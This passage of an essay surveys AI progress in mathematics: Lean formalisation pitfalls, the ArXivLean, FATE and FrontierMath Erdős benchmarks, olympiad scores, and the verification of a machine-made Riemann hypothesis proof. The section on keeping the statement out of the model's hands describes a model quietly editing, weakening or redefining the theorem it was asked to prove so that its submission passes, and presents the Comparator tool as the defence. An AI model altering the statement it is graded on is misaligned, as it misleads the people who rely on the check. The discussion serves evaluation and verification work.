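for infinitely many $n$. The square makes the order of subtraction irrelevant, and the only gap smaller than 2 is the one between 2 and 3, so in the integers this is exactly the conjecture. In the natural numbers $p_n-p_{n+1}$ is always 0, because the next prime is larger. The inequality then holds for every $n$, and a model could prove it in a few lines.

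Buzzard gives an example in which the mistake has the opposite effect. He defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a,b,c$ and all $n\ge 3$. The definition looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The statement is false, so no proof of it will compile.

A mistake that makes the statement false will be noticed sooner or later, because nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes it weaker is more dangerous, since the statement can still be proved, and the proof may even be suspiciously easy. The worst case is a statement whose conditions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from them.

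Experts can usually compare a short formal statement with its informal version, but some statements depend on many definitions. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A company called Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

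He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for a wrong definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition were so loose that the list covered more groups than it should, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still compile. A person still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

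### Keeping the statement out of the model's hands

A model that submits a whole file of code can also change the statement it was asked to prove, on purpose or by accident. It can add a condition, declare a new axiom, or redefine a term so that the same words state an easier theorem. Comparing the theorem's text with the original catches only some of these changes, because a redefinition elsewhere in the file leaves that text unchanged.

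A tool called Comparator closes this gap. A trusted author writes the statement in a separate file that the model cannot edit, and Comparator checks whether the theorem in the model's code has the same statement and uses the same definitions. The benchmark *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Anthropic calls it the standard validation tool and used it on an earlier result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function. Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the trusted author's statement.

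### Why formal proving was harder for models

Until recently, models were much worse at formal proofs than at informal ones. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with algebra problems at three levels of difficulty. Each model got 64 attempts per problem, and one accepted proof counted as solving it. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra tried the two harder sets on paper, with two and a half hours for five problems.

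| Set | Level | o3, in Lean | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in Lean | Researchers, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-M | Textbook exercises | 51.3% | 62.7% | Not tested |
| FATE-H | Honours and graduate exams | 3% | 3% | 73% |
| FATE-X | PhD qualifying exams and beyond | 0% | 0% | 21% |

No model did better than 3% on FATE-H or solved any FATE-X problem. The models failed mainly in translating their proofs into Lean. Most of them first worked out an informal proof, and mathematicians who read these proofs found them notably more accurate than the code that followed. The most common errors in the code were citing Mathlib theorems that do not exist and poor command of Lean. Departing from the meaning of the problem was the least common.

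Formal proving also takes more work than proving on paper. In FATE-X, 38% of the problem statements used concepts that Mathlib did not yet define, with an average of 2.4 such concepts in each of these statements. Jiang and colleagues supplied the definitions, but a model had to prove every basic fact about these concepts itself, whereas a person could look the facts up in a textbook.

The test also left out Lean's main advantage, the error messages that let a model repair a faulty step. Models had to write each proof in one attempt. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working with these messages but without a search tool, solved 47 of the 100 graduate algebra problems. It is also a much newer model, so the feedback explains only part of its result.

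### ArXivLean and its selected theorems

Dekoninck and colleagues run a harder test, ArXivLean, in which current models must write formal proofs of theorems from recent research papers. For the September 2026 edition, which has 53 questions, GPT-6 Astra chose new results with short statements and translated them into Lean. A person experienced in Lean then compared each translation with the claim in the paper. The models being tested can edit files and run the checker as they work.

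Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% (25 questions), Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% (21), GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8% (19) and Kimi K3.1 Pro 17.0% (9). Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus did best because it is better at programming, which would fit the FATE results, but its lead of six questions over Sol could easily be luck. Sol scores 90% or more on their final-answer questions, but those are different questions, so the gap between its two scores does not measure the difficulty of Lean alone.

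The scores depend heavily on a human reviewer, who keeps only theorems whose proofs someone could reasonably formalise. Without this step, the models score near zero. Opus 5.5 formally proved 47.2% of the new research theorems that an expert considered manageable, not 47.2% of all new research theorems.

Formal proof is probably harder for language models because of gaps in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. A paper can cite a theorem from 1983 in half a sentence, but a formal proof needs that theorem and everything it depends on in Lean. If Mathlib lacks the theorem, the model has to formalize it. Rare theorems are therefore a bigger obstacle in Lean, because knowing that such a theorem exists is not enough.

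Dekoninck and colleagues plan to relax the selection as models improve. They also describe a version of the test with no upper limit, in which the questions are open problems and the model may prove either the statement or its negation, so nobody would need to know the answers in advance. The accuracy of the formal statements would matter even more, because a misplaced subtraction could make an open problem look solved.

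### How mathematicians checked the results of late 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

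Buzzard found that of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, only that it accompanied the paper. By mid-November nobody had run the full set of tests on many of the other theorems, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect them to fail.

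The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two, so it propagated beyond a single derivation. If OpenAI had formalised the argument first, the faulty step would have left a goal that no tactic could legitimately close.

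The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a series of well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

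The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They organised their checks around four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
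| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | They wrote a file with only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. |

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded many of these checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled without an error, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs contained no `sorry`. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. An independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Because the export was plain data, any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected the result.

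For most AI-written proofs, the hardest question is whether the statement is right, but here it was easy to answer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the formal statement in Mathlib. The statement is that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the numbers $-2,-4,-6,\dots$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. It excludes 1 because the true function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to have one, which is also the reason for the odd subtraction rule. Experts had settled the statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof.

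Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the same day Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page prose draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. It claimed to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also covers. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Models can therefore speed up the reading of prose proofs too, but experts still have to weigh their reports, whereas the Lean checks settled the matter in a day.

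### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they do not learn that from 17 million lines of code. Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who expected the proof to stand, thought it would take years to distil its ideas.

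In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority." He does not think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

One answer is that mathematicians rely on authority all the time, citing theorems whose proofs they have never read and trusting the authors and a referee or two. Trust in Lean is easier to justify, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and several independent programs have to agree. This seems a good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't quite answer Friedman, who already believes it and is talking about being able to explain the proof himself.

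Hales would put less weight on understanding. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true, and does not usually need to know why. On this view, a checked proof that nobody understands already provides most of a proof's value, and the explanation can come later. Anyone trying to explain a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would at least know that the argument works, and would not spend years on it before finding a fatal gap.

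A paper that accompanies a formal proof may not contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper summarised by Torres, found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean code can establish the theorem without checking the written argument, so a reader who wants to understand the result from the paper still has to check the prose.

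Checking and understanding conflict least when the author already understands the proof. Taylor uses AI models to formalise his own papers, and has published instructions so that other mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model can do the same. He knows why his theorems are true before he formalises them, and uses Lean to check for mistakes.

How people build the formal library will also affect how much anyone can learn from it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but object to calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a good version could greatly expand mathematical exploration, while a bad one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

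## Whether these three difficulties still make mathematics a hard test

The board game Go has something close to all three difficulties. A game often lasts more than 200 moves, and one bad move can lose it. Almost every position in the middle of a game is new to both players, and even professionals disagree about whether a move was good. Yet in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and in 2017 a successor surpassed it after a few days of playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, so every practice game gave the program a reliable score to learn from.

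Machines can therefore learn a task quickly even if it has long dependent chains, unfamiliar cases and steps that are hard to judge. Whether mathematics is a hard benchmark also depends on which models are tested and how fast their developers can correct their weaknesses through training, so the conclusion may change over time.

### Olympiads from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 most models scored under 5% on the USAMO, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that month, scored 25%. That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42 at the IMO, exactly the gold medal threshold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). IMO graders marked the proofs from Google DeepMind, whose Gemini model worked in ordinary language within the contestants' 4.5 hours (Google DeepMind, 2025). A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into Lean for DeepMind's systems, which then took two to three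 days of computing. OpenAI arranged its own marking, with three former IMO medallists grading each proof independently (The Himalaya Times, 2025).

MathArena gave the same problems to publicly available models, and none reached 40%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and earned a good part of the marks on two others. Even for that, it had to write 32 drafts of each answer and judge them against each other in a knockout. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then reached gold-medal level with that summer's public models by having them check and revise their proofs in a loop. Catching and repairing errors therefore accounted for much of the gap between under 40% and a gold medal.

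Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25. He rated the unsolved one 50, which only two other IMO problems had received since 2000. Google had already reported in May that a version of Gemini solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The exam had no problem rated between 30 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had improved on that.

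Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since each had a single submission and left no logical gap in five proofs. That deserves more weight than the title suggests, because Premise 1 is about reliability. A model that can produce five complete proofs in five attempts has largely overcome the problem for proofs of that length and difficulty.

In 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USAMO, as graded by a jury of three models. At the IMO in Shanghai that July, the Chinese social-media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0, according to Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced full marks for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said that the IMO's organisers graded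 the solutions, that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and that the rules barred any human intervention.

InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Das is not an official marker, so these scores deserve less weight than RedNote's.

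Stricter marking still separated the five models that attempted the 2026 problems in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if any essential step lacked a proof. A model that had not written the proof audited it, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0 in the report's harness, so the software around a model could still change its medal result.

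The best-documented official entry came from the chip company NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 384 attempts at each problem in its first round, had two models give 16 verdicts on every attempt, and revised the best attempts if none was approved unanimously. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges and a separate jury of models had both put the total at about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave more credit than the IMO's graders did. When the researchers kept the system running after the contest, it found a better proof of Problem 6 in a search that took more than eight hours. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points out of seven.

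| Exam | System | Score | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | Former olympiad contestants |
| IMO 2025 | Best publicly available model | Under 40% | MathArena's judges |
| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind | 83% | IMO graders |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI | 83% | Three former medallists |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Three models |
| IMO 2026 | NVIDIA | 71% | IMO graders |
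| IMO 2026 | RedNote | 100% | IMO graders |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | A model, with medallists reviewing |

### Two ways for a score to stop informing

MathArena has retired all its competition benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues give saturation and contamination as the reasons, and these are different faults.

On a saturated benchmark the scores can be perfectly accurate, but telling two models apart near the top takes far more questions. If the true success rates are $p$ and $q$, and each model answers $n$ questions, the difference stands out clearly from chance (by two standard errors) once

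$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}.$$

An examiner needs about 200 questions to tell a model that solves 50% of them from one that solves 60%, but nearly 1,200 to tell 98% from 99%. The smaller difference can still matter a lot, since the better model fails half as often.

Contamination, where a model has seen the questions or their answers in training, inflates its score. If a model can solve a share $s$ of the problems and has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the rest, it will score $s+(1-s)m$. With $s=50\%$ and $m=20\%$, that is 60%, and an examiner can't tell from the score alone that the model memorised some of the answers. Examiners find contamination by comparing scores on old and new questions, as MathArena did with the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

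Saturation and contamination also need different fixes. Harder questions fix saturation, but they don't prevent contamination if they are public. New or secret questions fix contamination, but a new exam of the same difficulty would be just as saturated. The 2026 USAMO would be saturated with or without contamination. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the exam, so contamination is possible in principle, though the exam was probably too recent to appear much in the model's training text.

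Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, illustrates both. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight across two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 held-back problems, so the model solved 25% of those and 11% of the others, which gives no sign that access had helped.

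Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in early 2026, but GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 88% is on a revised version of the tier, so it is not exactly comparable with older scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model and describes the tier as saturated.

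### Research questions with answers

To replace competitions, MathArena uses questions drawn from new research papers. Its final-answer benchmark, ArXivMath, has a new edition most months. A model reads abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers, then writes one question from each remaining paper and checks that the paper supports the answer. A human reviewer makes the final decision. An edition costs roughly $100 in model calls and takes a day to review. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions had been open problems until the source paper appeared.

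Dekoninck and colleagues drop each edition after three months to limit contamination. They also compare a model's results on editions from before and after the model's release, and the two sets of results almost always agree.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
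| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

The benchmark's questions were also made harder in August, because models had caught up with the old ones. The leading model is already close to the top score again, but the benchmark still distinguishes well between the others.

MathArena also publishes one overall figure for each model, covering ArXivMath, the false statements of BrokenArXiv and the formal proofs of ArXivLean. By that measure the best model of May 2025, o4-mini, scores 17.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%. Few models have attempted every question, so Dekoninck and colleagues fill the gaps with a statistical method called item response theory. In its simplest form, each model has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of a right answer is

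$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model's results on the questions it attempted determine its $\theta$, which is then used to predict its results on the rest. The 17.6% is therefore an estimate of how o4-mini would do on questions written long after its release.

Some of the 63-point gain comes from models no longer claiming proofs of false statements, rather than from solving harder problems. The overall score is an average over 373 questions, and 163 of them come from BrokenArXiv, where admitting failure earns two points out of three. A program that always admitted failure there and got everything else wrong would score about 29% overall, well ahead of o4-mini. Claiming fewer such proofs is still progress on premise 3, because it saves readers work.

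### Practice that marks itself

Critics of the hard-benchmark argument can explain this rapid progress by arguing that checking, the third difficulty, can also help a model learn. Software can check final answers and formal proofs, so a model can attempt millions of problems and receive a score for each without a human marker. Checking is still a burden for someone reading a prose proof.

Some of the evidence fits this well. Before 2025 the strongest olympiad systems wrote formal proofs or used special geometry software, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute their growth largely to reliable checking, which let developers generate huge training sets. Dekoninck and colleagues showed on a small scale that a good source of test questions is also a good source of training data. They ran their question-writing programs on older papers, collected almost 6,000 questions with checkable answers, had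 one model answer them and trained a much smaller model on the results. The small model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The first gain is slight, but they used only one small model and a few thousand questions.

The gold medals fit less well. OpenAI's IMO team used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and avoided formal tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. NVIDIA's system had no access to Lean either. One of its models was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a model judge. Another was trained on 414,890 written examples. About 126,000 of these were proofs or revisions of proofs, and the rest, nearly 70%, were judgements of proofs or of earlier verdicts on proofs.

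So automatic checking cannot fully explain progress on prose proofs. Epoch AI's article on the 2025 IMO suggests a better explanation. No software can check a prose proof, but mathematicians have very well-developed criteria for validity, and a model can learn to apply them. Olympiad marking is strict and consistent enough to imitate. If this is right, the trainability argument holds in a weaker form, in which models train well on mathematics because people agree on what is correct, and formal checking is one way of using that agreement.

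The quality of the judges limits the weaker form. On Problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's judges and the separate jury overrated the same proofs. Training a model on rewards from such judges would reinforce proofs of that kind.

Progress seems slower on tasks where people do not agree on what is correct. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A small test by Dekoninck and colleagues points the same way. They gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to write a post for MathArena's blog on a topic of the agent's choice, and three of the researchers reviewed the results. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest mathematical models available, had trouble judging what other people would want to read. Each wrote a long piece on a single problem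 that was too technical for a general reader to follow. GLM-5.3 made a moderately interesting observation but wrote it up very badly. Only Claude Opus 5.5 produced something relevant with new insights, and it still needed editing.

Four blog posts are a tiny sample. Progress is also easier to see on verifiable tasks, while a reviewer of blog posts may raise the standard as the posts improve. Some of the gap could therefore be an effect of measurement, but probably not all of it, since reviewers also complained about weak exposition in First Proof's October batch, where the same systems solved most of the problems.

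### Sixty-eight open problems

The best argument that mathematics remains hard comes from unsolved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that AI or people relying heavily on it have solved in recent months. But a list of successes doesn't show how often models fail.

Terence Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take as their starting point. Tao named four weaknesses in the evidence:

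- Unreported failures. "Successes are announced and failures are not," so nobody can work out a success rate.
- Cost. Companies often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Human help. Skilled mathematicians may have steered the search through their prompts, which are mostly unpublished.
- Prior literature. Part of an announced solution may already have existed in print, and so in the training text.

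There are real examples of all four. When OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many, what the failures cost or how much guidance people gave. On prior literature, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that answered them, which is useful but is not proving something new.

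Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to avoid most of these weaknesses. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He chose 68 for their interest and difficulty, each worth a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. Every problem is a formal statement in Lean, and the model must prove it or its negation. Comparator, the tool that stops a model from changing the statement, determines whether the proof counts. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. Because the problems were open, no model could have memorised a full solution, though the literature might contain useful ideas.

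At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra cost about $10,000 per solved problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important result.

They then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and with bigger budgets, and solved three more problems. One was the oldest on the list, which Erdős posed around 1931, at the age of 18. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers, none larger than $N$, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, have this property, but sometimes a set with a slightly smaller largest number does too. For example, $\{3,5,6,7\}$ works, and its largest number is 7, while the first four powers of two go up to 8. Erdős conjectured that $N$ is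 always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are such sets with $N \le \varepsilon\, 2^n$.

The repeated attempts also roughly show how difficulty varies across the problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. On the other three problems it solved, four of ten attempts succeeded. It made 172 attempts on 56 more problems and solved none. If each of those attempts had had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of 172 failures would be only about 3%. Most of the problems therefore seem well beyond Astra's ability, and a few well within it. If Astra failed mainly through random slips, its successes would be scattered across many problems. More likely, it lacks a workable plan for most of them, and repeated attempts help least with that kind of failure. All the attempts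 together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, but raised the number of solved problems only from two to five.

However, the 3% understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument and then be unable to write it in Lean for $300. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the prose proof took 18 pages and a later formal version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines formalized a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite.

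Open problems are also an odd way to show that mathematics is hard. By definition, every mathematician who had tried one of these 68 had failed, so the human score at launch was zero as well. Every subject has questions that nobody can answer, but in mathematics someone can score an attempt at such a question within minutes, without knowing the answer beforehand. That is a reason to use mathematics as a test, but it isn't evidence that models do badly at it. The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

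The list is shrinking quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the total in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came at once, in OpenAI's October release. Nobody fixed the budget or counted the failures, so the 25% is not a score and is weak evidence of what one model can do for $300. The 17 solutions may soon reach the training text of new models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends. Later models will therefore face a shorter list, made up increasingly of problems that earlier ones could not solve.
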